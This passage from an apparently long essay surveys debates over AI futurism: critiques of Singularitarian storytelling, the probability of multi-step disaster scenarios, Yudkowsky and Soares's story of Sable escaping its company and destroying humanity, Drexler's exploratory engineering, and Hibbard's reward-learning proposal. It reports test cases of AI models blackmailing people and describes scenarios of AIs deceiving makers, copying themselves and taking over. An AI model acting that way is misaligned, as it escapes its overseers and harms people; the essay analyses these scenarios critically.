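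One of his readers, Nick Tarleton, answered that the technical questions remain whatever one thinks of the people asking them. One was whether a small group with modest resources could build a machine that gave it a large advantage over the rest of the world. Tarleton accepted that religious-sounding ideas are usually nonsense, but said that the rule need not always hold. Jim Fehlinger, who regularly sided with Carrico, replied that nobody had convinced the wider intellectual world that such machines were plausible. Another reader asked in what year a public discussion of nuclear weapons would first have been useful.

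Tarleton was right about the method. Carrico could have drawn up the same table of divine attributes whether superintelligence was ten years away or impossible, so the table does not help decide which is true. Fehlinger's test is also a poor one for planners, who may need to act before most experts agree. But large companies, not Tarleton's small group with modest resources, built the leading AI systems of 2026. They did so with enormous investment and under the ordinary commercial and political pressures that Carrico had accused the Singularitarians of ignoring.

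A commenter on the October post pressed Carrico on whether anyone can do without speculation about the distant future. The commenter argued that if today's five-year-olds had a substantial chance of living a thousand healthy years and today's fifty-year-olds did not, that would be a reason to put more effort into saving the younger group, so a choice made now depends on a model of the future. Carrico answered that he had nothing against models, imagination or foresight. He wanted them to start from present conditions and to include several scenarios reflecting the different people affected.

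In January 2008 Carrico discussed a remark by Fehlinger that some futurists, meaning Anissimov and Yudkowsky, now dismissed all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. Fehlinger said the same people had held the opposite view ten years earlier, and he suspected that they resented the leading novelists for not taking them seriously. In *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), Carrico added that futurists and novelists were competing for the same readers. He thought a futurist's scenario was often just science fiction without the characters, plot or suspense, written by someone who then claimed to be a kind of social scientist. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his actual argument was in the 2007 essay, where he had considered the usual case for fiction as an aid to visualisation.

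Fehlinger was partly right about the change, since Yudkowsky's 1999 charter had sought out science-fiction authors, though only as popularisers. Carrico made an argument much like Yudkowsky's in the same post. He noted that Frankenstein's monster, the golem and armies of clones kept turning up in discussions that influenced real health policy, although none of them exist. In the comments he complained that the word "chimera" makes people picture a mythical monster when the real animal has a few unexpected neurons.

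Carrico and Yudkowsky agreed more than either admitted. Both distrusted relying on a single vivid story about the future. Carrico's favourite futurist, Jamais Cascio, offered several scenarios at a time and presented none as a prediction. Yudkowsky wanted probabilities spread over the alternatives. Cascio's method makes it harder to mistake one story for the future, but without probabilities nobody can decide beforehand which scenario deserves the most money or judge afterwards whether he was right.

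### Film plots and hypotheses

Carrico was criticising things that futurists had actually written, but the computer scientist Amnon Eden thought other critics were attacking films. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policy makers from a small London think tank called the Sapience Project, he separated researchers' hypotheses from the singularity of popular culture, in which a malevolent machine such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films sends robots to gun people down. Eden wrote that most of the researchers explicitly rejected this plot, but that critics often attacked it anyway and sometimes attributed it to authors who had taken care to disown it. He gave two press articles, from 2014 and 2015, as examples, which are too few to show that this happened often.

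He said the researchers' hypothesis was that the danger comes from indifference. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without wanting to exterminate it. A superintelligence with some other purpose might treat people the same way. The difference between hatred and indifference matters for planning, because anyone watching only for signs of hatred would miss an indifferent machine.

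Eden used stories himself. He granted that some science fiction had greatly helped people understand how AI might behave, and he recommended the old tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets powerful forces to work and cannot stop them, as a better guide than the *Terminator*. He also used Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its programmers made a mistake in its goals. That machine is as hypothetical as Skynet, but the example is more useful because someone can state the argument behind it without the story and then challenge the premises.

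One of those premises has since become harder to defend. Eden thought that people could safely ignore the idea of machines spontaneously developing human traits such as malice. Developers now train AI systems on vast quantities of human writing, which is an obvious source of such traits, so the traits need not arise spontaneously.

### The arithmetic of detail

Suppose a story about an AI disaster has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the story is probably false even though every step sounds likely. Adding a detail can make a scenario easier to picture but never more probable, because the new detail must be true as well as all the old ones.

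Someone who doubts the disaster will usually stop at the low probability of one particular story. Someone who fears it will reply that the story is only one way to reach the same result. If there are five independent routes to disaster, each with an 11% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 44%. With twenty such routes, it is about 90%. The two people may be using the same numbers without contradicting each other, because the first is estimating the chance of one plot and the second the chance of disaster by any route.

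But the routes are unlikely to be independent. All five may require that someone builds a very capable machine, that its goals conflict with human interests and that its makers fail to notice in time. Suppose the routes share five of their ten steps. The chance that all the shared steps happen is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If they do, each route has a 33% chance of being completed, and the chance that at least one is completed is about 86%. The chance of disaster is therefore 0.33 × 0.86, or about 28%. Adding more routes that share these steps cannot raise it above 33%. A long list of possible weapons thus does little to persuade someone who doubts that the machine would want to use them.

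Dependence between the steps can also help the storyteller. A machine that can deceive its makers is more likely than average to be able to copy itself to other computers, but people often estimate each step by itself and then multiply. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance on its own, multiplying gives 11%, which assumes that the steps are independent. The chance of all ten could be as high as 80%, if they happen or fail together, or as low as zero, if at least one always fails.

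The number of steps is also a choice. A hostile reader can make "the AI escapes" look improbable by dividing it into six smaller events, and can do the same to a future in which everything goes well. Later planning scenarios such as *AI 2027* attach dates to their steps, which at least lets readers check them one at a time.

### An invented AI called Sable

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. One of its three parts is a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from Galvanic, the company that made it, then becomes superintelligent and destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this plot themselves, so its critics are not attributing a Hollywood story to them.

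Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book for offering parables in place of evidence. The three had a stake in the answer, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics, they say, expect its work to destroy the world. They noted that nearly every chapter begins with an allegory or is itself a story. The chapter with the main argument, that training gives an AI motives its developers did not intend, has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink. They found practically no experimental research in it. They concluded that the method was closer to theology than to science, because Yudkowsky and Soares reasoned at length about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist and made no predictions that could be tested on present systems.

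The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists real incidents, including AI models that blackmailed people in tests and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They took these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answered that blackmail and antisemitism are distinctly human, and rare among the millions of daily conversations people have with AI. They wrote that a colleague who brings cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should think so without specific evidence.

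This criticism is strong where it concerns testing. Barnett and his co-authors asked what the theory implies about weaker systems, without demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof. That is a fair question to put to anyone who wants governments to act on the theory. They were less fair about invented examples. They rejected an analogy with dragons because dragons do not exist, shortly after supporting their own view with an equally imaginary example, many generations of genetically enhanced humans. A commenter on a repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument about them is not worthless just because it lacks an experiment. That is true, but readers must then be able to find the argument's premises. Ethics Unwrapped, a site run by the University of Texas, found claims presented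 as fairy tales and science fiction particularly hard to assess, and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of premises that the authors had not fully explained.

Ben Goertzel, the AGI developer, made nearly the opposite complaint. In a passage that Clark (2025) quoted to a mailing list in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Goertzel agreed that nobody can be certain AGI won't lead to human extinction. But he called the leap from that uncertainty to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". On this view, the authors had imagined too little because they considered only one outcome.

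In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they picked the story's setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". According to *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they made the fictional AI company fairly careful so that readers would not attribute the disaster to their cynicism about such companies, though they believe the most reckless ones would be much worse. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible course of events. They consider it entirely plausible that Sable, the story's AI, could have become superintelligent almost at once, but thought readers would find such a fast-moving story less plausible. They add that real history has included stranger and more sudden events, such as the news on 6 August 1945 that an atomic bomb had fallen on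 Japan.

These answers are candid, and most of them are about storytelling. Yudkowsky had warned in 2007 that stories and forecasts have different requirements, and here the authors set the speed of events partly by what readers would accept. By his own rule about Tunç Blumenthal, a reader may conclude only that they chose to depict a slow expansion, not that the expansion would be slow. They did not commit the fallacy themselves, since they argued for their thesis separately and did not cite Sable's escape as proof that an AI would escape. The risk, which Yudkowsky had described better than any of his reviewers, is that readers may remember Sable as the 1997 audience remembered Skynet.

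Some of the story's details turned out to be unnecessary. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context retelling* lists the changes that the video channel AI in Context made when it retold the story. In the book, Sable has a humanlike long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. The channel left out inventions like these to simplify the story, and remarked that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. If two of the ten steps in the earlier example are unnecessary, the chance that all the necessary steps happen rises from 11% to 17%.

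### A detail that came true

Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity*, a reader of the story estimated that the computing cost about $3 million and asked why the world around Sable looked so ordinary. An AI that good at mathematics would probably be very useful for all kinds of other work, as would the slightly weaker systems before it. The commenter thought Galvanic could be impressed by Sable and still greatly underestimate it only if ability had jumped suddenly or each generation of AI had hidden more of what it could do than the last.

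On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035. But Alpöge's own timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with a result that OpenAI, a rival company, announced on 6 October. The forecasters were surprised, as people in the story might have been, but the commenter was right to expect strong AI mathematics from more than one source before such a proof.

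Yudkowsky responded that people had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other theorem, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expected the same methods to work on anything a computer can test definitively, including the design of better AI. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepted that superintelligence might now be close but drew the opposite conclusion about the danger. Claude had become a superhuman mathematician that a person could leave unsupervised for weeks, and it had not tried to break out or cheat. Snider thought such a system might therefore be able to do safety research. A commenter replied that this is good news only if making a superintelligence reliably safe is not much harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

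The proof confirms only one step of the Sable story. In the ten-step example, making one 80% step certain raises the chance of the whole from 11% to 13%. If people had given that step only a 10% chance, confirming it would multiply the total by ten. Those who had thought such mathematics was far beyond AI should therefore change their minds the most. But the dispute with Barnett and his co-authors was mainly about what goals an AI would have, and Yudkowsky's warning sign concerned ability. Claude's good behaviour is some evidence against the idea that a machine this capable will turn on its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that friendly behaviour shows little about the motives of systems trained to appear friendly. That may be true, but they still need to say what evidence would count against their view.

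### What a story can establish

Decades before the proof, people in this circle were already telling a story about a machine with the same task, which LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces to Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to do so, killing everyone. Claude needed nothing of the kind, but the story still counts against the claim that a machine with a harmless task must be harmless. That claim covers every possible case, so a single coherent counterexample refutes it, provided that each step really is possible. The counterexample doesn't have to be likely.

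Writing out a scenario can also expose a missing step. An author who writes the scene in which an AI "takes over" must decide who makes the virus and where the stolen program runs, details that a summary can leave vague. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to precautions that would make such scenes harder to write. Governments could require DNA synthesis laboratories to check that they are not making anything known to be dangerous, and a major effort on internet security would leave an AI fewer places to hide its code. The commenter who asked why Sable's world looked so ordinary found a different gap, in the story's account of earlier AI development.

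A story cannot make the events in it more probable. Readers who had never thought of a particular route to disaster may reasonably raise their estimate after reading about it, but they are correcting an omission, and the size of the correction should depend on facts about laboratories, computers and companies. A one-paragraph summary of the same facts should raise their estimate by the same amount. If a full story with characters and dialogue raises it further, the difference comes from the storytelling. Yudkowsky and Soares call their ending their best guess at what is physically possible, and the way to check that guess is to work through the physics.

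## Calculation from physical law: what could be built

The best-known attempt to work out the physics of machines that nobody could yet build was in nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described machines the size of large molecules that would make almost anything by guiding chemical reactions to chosen places. Drexler was careful to call this "exploratory engineering" rather than scientific research, according to the historian McCray's *The Once & Future Nano King* (2013). People who worried about AI later took an interest in the method. LessWrong's 2010 wiki entry *Exploratory engineering* recommends it for showing that people may one day achieve things that sound absurd, and lists the intelligence explosion among the related topics.

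### The rules

Unlike ordinary engineers, who design things for someone to make, exploratory engineers design things to find out what a future factory could make. Nick Szabo, an Extropian later known for his ideas about digital money, explained the practice in *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994) to people who kept asking why nanotechnologists only talked. He compared it to theoretical computer science, where theorists start from an abstract computer, work out which problems are easy, hard or impossible, and leave the programming to others. Exploratory engineers work the same way, but start from the laws of physics.

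Those laws have to be mature, tested so thoroughly that no likely discovery would spoil the design. The design should be simple, with wide safety margins, so that it still works if some of the estimates are wrong. Drexler added rules for rejecting designs in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which Phoenix quotes at length in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. The rules exclude any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or that needs a material stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models.

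A design that survives sets a lower bound on what future engineers could achieve. They may do far better with a design nobody has thought of, so the exploratory engineer doesn't have to find the best one. The result doesn't include a price or a date. Szabo insisted that the point was to show what *can* happen rather than predict what will.

Szabo gave two examples of work that breaks the rules. One was designing wormholes, because the physical theory behind them is too new. The other was assuming a dramatic breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting. Scientists had no proven theory for that in the 1960s and still had none when he wrote, so the breakthrough would have to come from science, not engineering. He regarded predicting a new theory as a completely different task from designing with an old one.

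Szabo admitted that many people thought little of exploratory engineering, mainly because it resembled science fiction. He replied that the economic and ecological projections in public debate were more fictional, since they rested on much weaker theories than mature physics. He called long-range projections that ignored exploratory engineering "at best complete nonsense". This goes too far, because someone projecting the population in fifty years has to say what will happen, and good physics about what could happen doesn't tell them that. A planner needs both the forecast and the physics, and the plan's uncertainty will usually depend on the weaker theory.

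Szabo saw a gap on the economic side and proposed "exploratory business plans", which were cost projections and cash-flow spreadsheets for technologies that did not exist. He had written several, including one for mining gold on Mars that assumed ores as rich as those prehistoric people found on Earth. When people wished him luck finding investors, he thought they had missed the point, which was to learn which technologies might pay for themselves along the way. Another list member, Tim May, had warned of a "product desert" between existing industry and nanotechnology, a long stretch of development with nothing to sell. Szabo also saw a personal use for such plans in deciding whether to have one's body frozen after death, which he thought was the most important long-range decision most readers faced. He wrote that Pascal's wager would look much better to him if he could read the "blueprints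 and spreadsheets for Heaven".

### The rocket

Spaceflight is the example that Drexler and his supporters cite most often, and it shows the method at its best. A rocket moves forward by throwing mass backwards. If a rocket of mass *m* throws out a small mass d*m* at speed *v*, its own speed rises by *v* × d*m*/*m*. Adding up these small gains while the fuel burns gives the rocket equation:

Δ*v* = *v* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

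Here Δ*v* is the total gain in speed, *m*₀ the mass with fuel and *m*₁ the mass without it. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. The fuelled rocket must therefore weigh e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5 times, as much as the empty one. With an exhaust speed of only 2 km/s, it would have to weigh 110 times as much.

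A ratio of 8.5 leaves about 11.8% of the starting weight for everything except fuel. If the tanks and engines take up 10%, the payload is 1.8%. If they take up 12%, the rocket cannot reach orbit. A careful designer would not rely on such a thin margin, but can widen it by dividing the rocket into two stages and dropping the first when it is empty. Suppose each stage supplies half the speed, and its tanks and engines weigh 10% of everything it has to lift, including its own weight. The payload is then 5.9% of the starting weight. Even if the tanks and engines weigh twice as much as expected, the payload is still about 2%, so the rocket can reach orbit despite a large error in the designer's estimate.

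Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler making the same point about what people knew early in the twentieth century. Nobody had the expertise or metalworking techniques to build large aerospace vehicles. But engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures fairly accurately, so those who studied the question were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

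Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his calculation in 1903, 54 years before Sputnik. Denain and Ho (2026) write in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that this was 41 years before a rocket first reached outer space. He could not have worked out either interval from the equation, because both depended on two world wars and on governments that wanted missiles. Denain and Ho's other example of success is Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay signals around the world by satellite, which was about 19 years early. They admit that they picked both examples to make their point, and that the record might look much worse if all the failed attempts were known.

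The rocket was also an unusually easy case. Engineers could calculate its gain in speed from just the exhaust speed and the two masses, all of which they could measure or estimate beforehand. Drexler wanted to apply the method to machines with millions of parts.

### Gears made of atoms

The central machine in Drexler's scheme was the assembler, a programmable device with a molecular robot arm that could build other devices, including copies of itself. In 1990, the *Whole Earth Review* printed a debate about whether chemistry allowed such a machine. Simson Garfinkel, a science journalist who had studied chemistry at MIT, argued against the idea in *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990). When he showed Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists, many laughed, and others refused to comment on what they saw as science fiction.

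Some of his objections were about handling atoms and molecules. A lone atom sticks to almost anything, so an arm could pick one up easily but might not have enough energy to release it. To handle larger fragments of molecules, an arm would have to bond with them, and the proteins that do this in nature each work with only one or two kinds of fragment. The MIT chemist Robert Silby objected that molecules aren't rigid parts, because they vibrate and bend. Garfinkel added that the machine could not see what it was doing, whereas molecules in nature avoid this problem by colliding at random until they meet in the right position.

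Drexler replied that everything vibrates and machines work anyway. He agreed that vibrations from heat become a crucial problem at this scale, and said he had calculated them for assembler arms. He conceded that he had sometimes written as though assemblers would place single atoms, when a typical operation would add several. He said the arms would hold specialised tools with a standard handle, and wouldn't need vision because their parts would arrive in known positions, as on a conveyor belt. Random motion would bring in the raw materials at the start but play no part in assembly.

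The most specific charge came from another MIT chemist, Rick Danheiser, who said that some structures in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer could not exist because they contained a notoriously unstable ring of four carbon atoms. Drexler replied that such rings do not fall apart by themselves but react with one another when they meet, and that a machine holding them in place would keep them apart. He telephoned Danheiser, who, by Drexler's account, agreed. Garfinkel repeated the charge in his second article and wrongly said that the rings would "disintegrate" at 25 degrees above absolute zero. This was the most useful part of the debate because a named chemist objected to a particular structure and received an answer that other chemists could check.

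Garfinkel had a better complaint about the form of the argument. If he convinced Drexler that one arrangement of atoms was unstable, Drexler could simply draw another and ask, "Well, how about this one?" This is a legitimate reply when the aim is to establish a lower bound, because one working design is enough. Suppose each part of a machine could be made in five ways, each with an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 97%, so finding a fault in one does little to weaken the case for that part. But a machine that needs twenty such parts has only about a 53% chance of having a working option for all of them. With only one option per part, as in a single detailed story, the chance would be about one in a million, so having alternatives makes an exploratory design much stronger, but not strong enough to make a complicated machine safe to assume.

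Garfinkel also disliked how confidently Drexler wrote about what nanotechnology "will do". Drexler replied that his designs were not predictions and were meant only to show that certain capabilities were physically possible. He pointed out that engineers often discuss projects before starting them, and that members of the British Interplanetary Society had argued in the 1930s that rockets could reach the Moon. Yet in the same debate he called nanotechnology "effectively inevitable" and expected it to be the dominant manufacturing technology of the coming century. Neither claim follows from a calculation about gears. Years later, in *Edge*'s *Drexler's Law*, he offered a "law" that physical technology evolves towards the limits set by physical law, which is also a claim about history.

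### From "impossible" to "very much more difficult"

Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In September 2001 he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) printed this beside Smalley's remark from eleven months earlier that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

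*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) summarises Smalley's two objections. The "fat fingers" objection was that controlling a reaction would take about ten manipulators, and there isn't room for them around a few atoms. The "sticky fingers" objection, much like Garfinkel's, was that atoms would stick to the manipulator. Drexler replied that his designs did not need ten fingers in one place and that experimenters had already moved atoms one at a time. In their final exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley argued that chemistry as precise as Drexler wanted needs something like an enzyme working in water, which would rule out most of the products Drexler had in mind. Drexler said he was instead proposing machines that hold and position reactive molecules without enzymes or a solvent. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of scaring children with stories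 of runaway nanobots, and Drexler ended by asking for more research on whole systems.

Jacob Rintamaki, who wanted to run experiments of his own, thought that Drexler had won the debate with Smalley. Drexler probably had won on the narrow question of whether Smalley had proved assemblers impossible. Such a proof has to rule out every design, as the no-cloning theorem did in 1982 for machines that copy unknown quantum states. Smalley had ruled out a kind of manipulator that Drexler was not proposing. But the failure of Smalley's argument did not show that an assembler would work.

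Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that scientists should look for specific errors in the calculations and, if they found none, say "I don't know" and let engineers try. This is a fair demand to make of someone who says a design is impossible, but less fair to someone who says only that it is unfinished, since nobody can point to an error in a part that hasn't been designed.

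In 2006, a US National Academies committee took a position between the two sides in *A Matter of Size*, its review of the federal nanotechnology programme. The committee accepted that theoretical calculations could be made about such manufacturing systems, and it did not find that Drexler had broken any physical law. But it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of chemical reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies the systems would eventually achieve. This was a serious criticism of Drexler's method, because he claimed to have put lower bounds on speeds and error rates. The committee recommended funding experiments that connected with the theory.

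In a Soft Machines blog post from about 2005, *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones agreed that molecular machines are possible, because living cells are full of them. He called *Nanosystems* a carefully written book and found no obvious errors in it, but many vital components were "black boxes" whose workings Drexler had not specified. At this scale, surfaces attract each other strongly and heat jostles everything. Jones believed that Drexler's supporters seriously underestimated the trouble this would cause for scaled-down gears and bearings, especially at room temperature. Even the supporters disagreed about how to get from existing technology to the first assembler. Jones concluded that the project would be far harder than they thought.

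In the comments, Jones proposed a stricter test. Engineers should ask whether a technology is worth having, and compare it with the alternatives that will exist many decades from now, not today's. Rockets passed easily because there was no other way into orbit. Jones expected Drexler's machines to fail this test because biology and softer materials might do much of the same work sooner. His colleague Philip Moriarty complained that Drexler had designed an entire industry based on chemical steps that nobody had examined in enough detail. Moriarty later won public funding in Britain to test some of them.

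### What people have built

Experimenters can pick up individual atoms and put them down where they want. In 1990 Don Eigler's team at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface cooled to four degrees above absolute zero. In 2003 a Japanese group removed and replaced single silicon atoms by purely mechanical means, which Rintamaki considers one of the most important results in the field because it showed that Drexler's kind of chemistry was possible. Others have since made a rewritable memory out of individual atoms. Chemists have made molecular motors by ordinary synthesis, and biologists can fold DNA into complicated three-dimensional shapes.

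Nobody has built an assembler. The assembler arm designed in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms. Rintamaki found in 2024 that no one had made even a motor by positioning molecules mechanically, and that the motors made by ordinary chemistry fell far short of the performance Drexler had calculated. A detailed 2008 proposal for a minimal set of diamond-building tools had led to no published experiments.

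Advocates who gave dates have a poor record. Jones reported with disbelief that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had called a working fabricator plausible "within a decade". The war that Yudkowsky expected before 2015 would have required nanotechnology that still doesn't exist. Other advocates were more careful. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter for general readers, says the timing depends on what people do with their time and money.

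The record is much weaker evidence about whether an assembler is possible, partly because hardly anyone has tried to make one. Government money in the United States went almost entirely to the chemistry and materials research that Smalley favoured. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the advocates' view that refusing to think systematically about what people cannot yet build will probably delay building it. That may be partly true, but investors had 34 years after *Nanosystems* to find a profitable first product on the way to an assembler, and did not find one. May's product desert seems to have been real, and the physics did not show how wide it was.

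### Hanson's question about speed

Hanson, the economist who had disputed Vinge's singularity, called Drexler one of his heroes. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias in 2013, he accepted that physical law allows full nanotechnology and that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. He objected to the conclusions Drexler drew from that work in a new book, *Radical Abundance*, where Drexler expected the technology to arrive rather suddenly and worried about abrupt shifts in military power and about terrorists.

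Hanson wrote that Drexler had taken great pains to show that advanced nanotechnology was possible, but had given no argument that it would come suddenly, beyond the fact that whoever had it could do many things quickly. A modern jet can circle the world in a couple of days, but it doesn't follow that the first country with any industry could have conquered the world. Many intermediate steps lie between existing technology and the limits of physics, and people could take several centuries to work through them at the present rate of progress, or millennia at a tenth of that rate, without contradicting Drexler's calculations.

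Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation* people had come 10% to 30% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration, and so had one to three centuries to go. At a constant rate his percentages give about 60 to 240 years, so his range is a loose rounding. The percentages are only impressions, and he asked experts for better estimates. But he was right that the dispute was no longer about physics, since he and Drexler agreed about what could exist and disagreed about how technologies develop. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) similarly describes prominent disputes about AGI as philosophical disagreements, more about the history and future of technological change than about the machines.

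One of Hanson's readers thought one or two centuries was about right if human minds did the work, but said it would be perfectly reasonable to expect an acceleration if machine intelligence did much of it. Yudkowsky had assumed the reverse order of events in 1999, when he wanted superintelligence quickly because he expected nanotechnology to come first.

### How much of superintelligence is physics

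Exploratory engineering depends on a mature theory, and none exists for intelligence. Nobody can write an equation that predicts from a program's description how well it could run a company or discover a drug. By Szabo's rules, most claims about what a superintelligence could think of belong with long-range weather forecasting, because they assume a scientific advance that has not happened.

Some claims about superintelligent machines rest on physics. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about a thousandth of a second to cross ten centimetres of brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could pass a signal from one end to the other as quickly as a brain does, and a small machine could do it far more quickly. Physics also doesn't limit a machine's memory to what would fit in a skull.

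Energy allows a more precise calculation. At room temperature, a computer must spend at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit of information. The results Rintamaki lists from *Nanosystems* include a computer that performs 10¹⁶ instructions per second for each watt of power. That is 10⁻¹⁶ joules per instruction, about 35,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit, which leaves the generous margin the method calls for. On the 20 watts that a human brain uses, such a computer would perform 2 × 10¹⁷ instructions per second. It is unclear whether that would be enough for human-level thought, because estimates of the computing needed to match a brain differ by factors of a thousand and more. They differ this much because nobody knows which details of the brain matter.

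Exploratory engineering is no longer needed to show that AI systems can be copied, because AI companies already run many copies of the same system at once. Sending a one-terabyte program over a ten-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes, while training a human expert takes decades.

If a program can do an expert's work, calculation strongly supports the claim that people could run it fast and in large numbers. The human brain shows that expert-level intelligence is possible on 20 watts, but it is not evidence for a mind as far above people as Vinge imagined. Living cells similarly show that molecular machines are possible, without being evidence for diamond gears. Calculations of speed and energy do not determine how much a machine's judgement improves with more computing, how well it can predict or persuade people, or what it will try to achieve. Researchers have tried to answer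 the last of these questions with mathematical models of idealised agents.

Physics and mathematics can also limit what any intelligence could do, but planners have made less use of these limits. Small errors in a weather forecast grow until the forecast is useless. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence, and anyone who claims it could foresee the course of a war should explain why wars are more predictable than the weather.

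Developers built AI without a theory. They trained large neural networks first and found out afterwards what the networks could do, whereas Tsiolkovsky could calculate what a rocket would do half a century before one reached orbit. Exploratory engineers therefore no longer have to calculate how to build a capable AI, and can start from one and ask what it could make.

### What an army of AI engineers could build

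Denain and Ho asked for this in July 2026. They were responding to claims like Ajeya Cotra's, who expected a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechology or spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light within a year or two. Denain and Ho thought it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it took over AI research. But in their view, people who had thought hard about how good the AIs might be had hardly considered how difficult the technologies were.

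In their Epoch AI newsletter, they proposed a three-step procedure. First, a researcher picks one technology and defines it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself and sends them on. Second, the researcher makes explicit assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they can operate. Third, the researcher estimates how long the AI workers would take or what resources they would need. Varying the assumptions shows which ones matter.

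They could name only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system in an economy with abundant robot labour. Binder found that the system could double in size on a scale of weeks. At one doubling every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. They also cited an older calculation by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who combined a 1980s probe design with a procedure for dismantling planets and argued, without special assumptions about AI, that humanity could launch a project to colonise the reachable universe within decades.

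Denain and Ho have a good answer to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs, each as good as a top human expert at nearly everything, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. This gives a lower bound, as Drexler's argument does, but it is based on minds instead of materials. If the calculation shows that expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but the people arguing about it would then know which extra ability they disagree about.

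Their last step, however, requires an estimate of time, which Szabo and Drexler's method deliberately leaves out. Time is hard to estimate because thinking is only part of the work. For example, human researchers might need 1,000 experiments to develop a technology, each depending on the one before and taking nine days of thought and one day in the laboratory. They would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years. AIs that think a hundred times faster would need 1,090 days, or about three years, and AIs that think infinitely fast would still need 1,000 days. This illustrates More's objection to Vinge, that a faster mind has to wait for its experiments. It also illustrates Cotra's side of the argument, because taking three years instead of 27 would be an enormous change. Better researchers might also need fewer experiments, or find ways to run them side by side.

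The answer therefore depends on how many slow steps a technology requires. An engineer can estimate that number for Binder's solar plant from parts that people already make. Nobody knows the number for an assembler, because the design in *Nanosystems* still contains black boxes and nobody has made the first motor.

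## Formal models: what an idealised agent would do

To study what a future machine would try to achieve, some researchers defined an idealised agent, a mathematical model of a decision-maker, and worked out how it would behave. A precise definition is useful in an argument because its author can't quietly change it when someone finds a fault. Yudkowsky found he needed one in June 2006, when he argued with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists.

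### Smiley faces

In a 2001 article that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded whenever people were happy. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act in ways that earn more reward. Yudkowsky had already called the design "invariably fatal" in 2003, and Hibbard had replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

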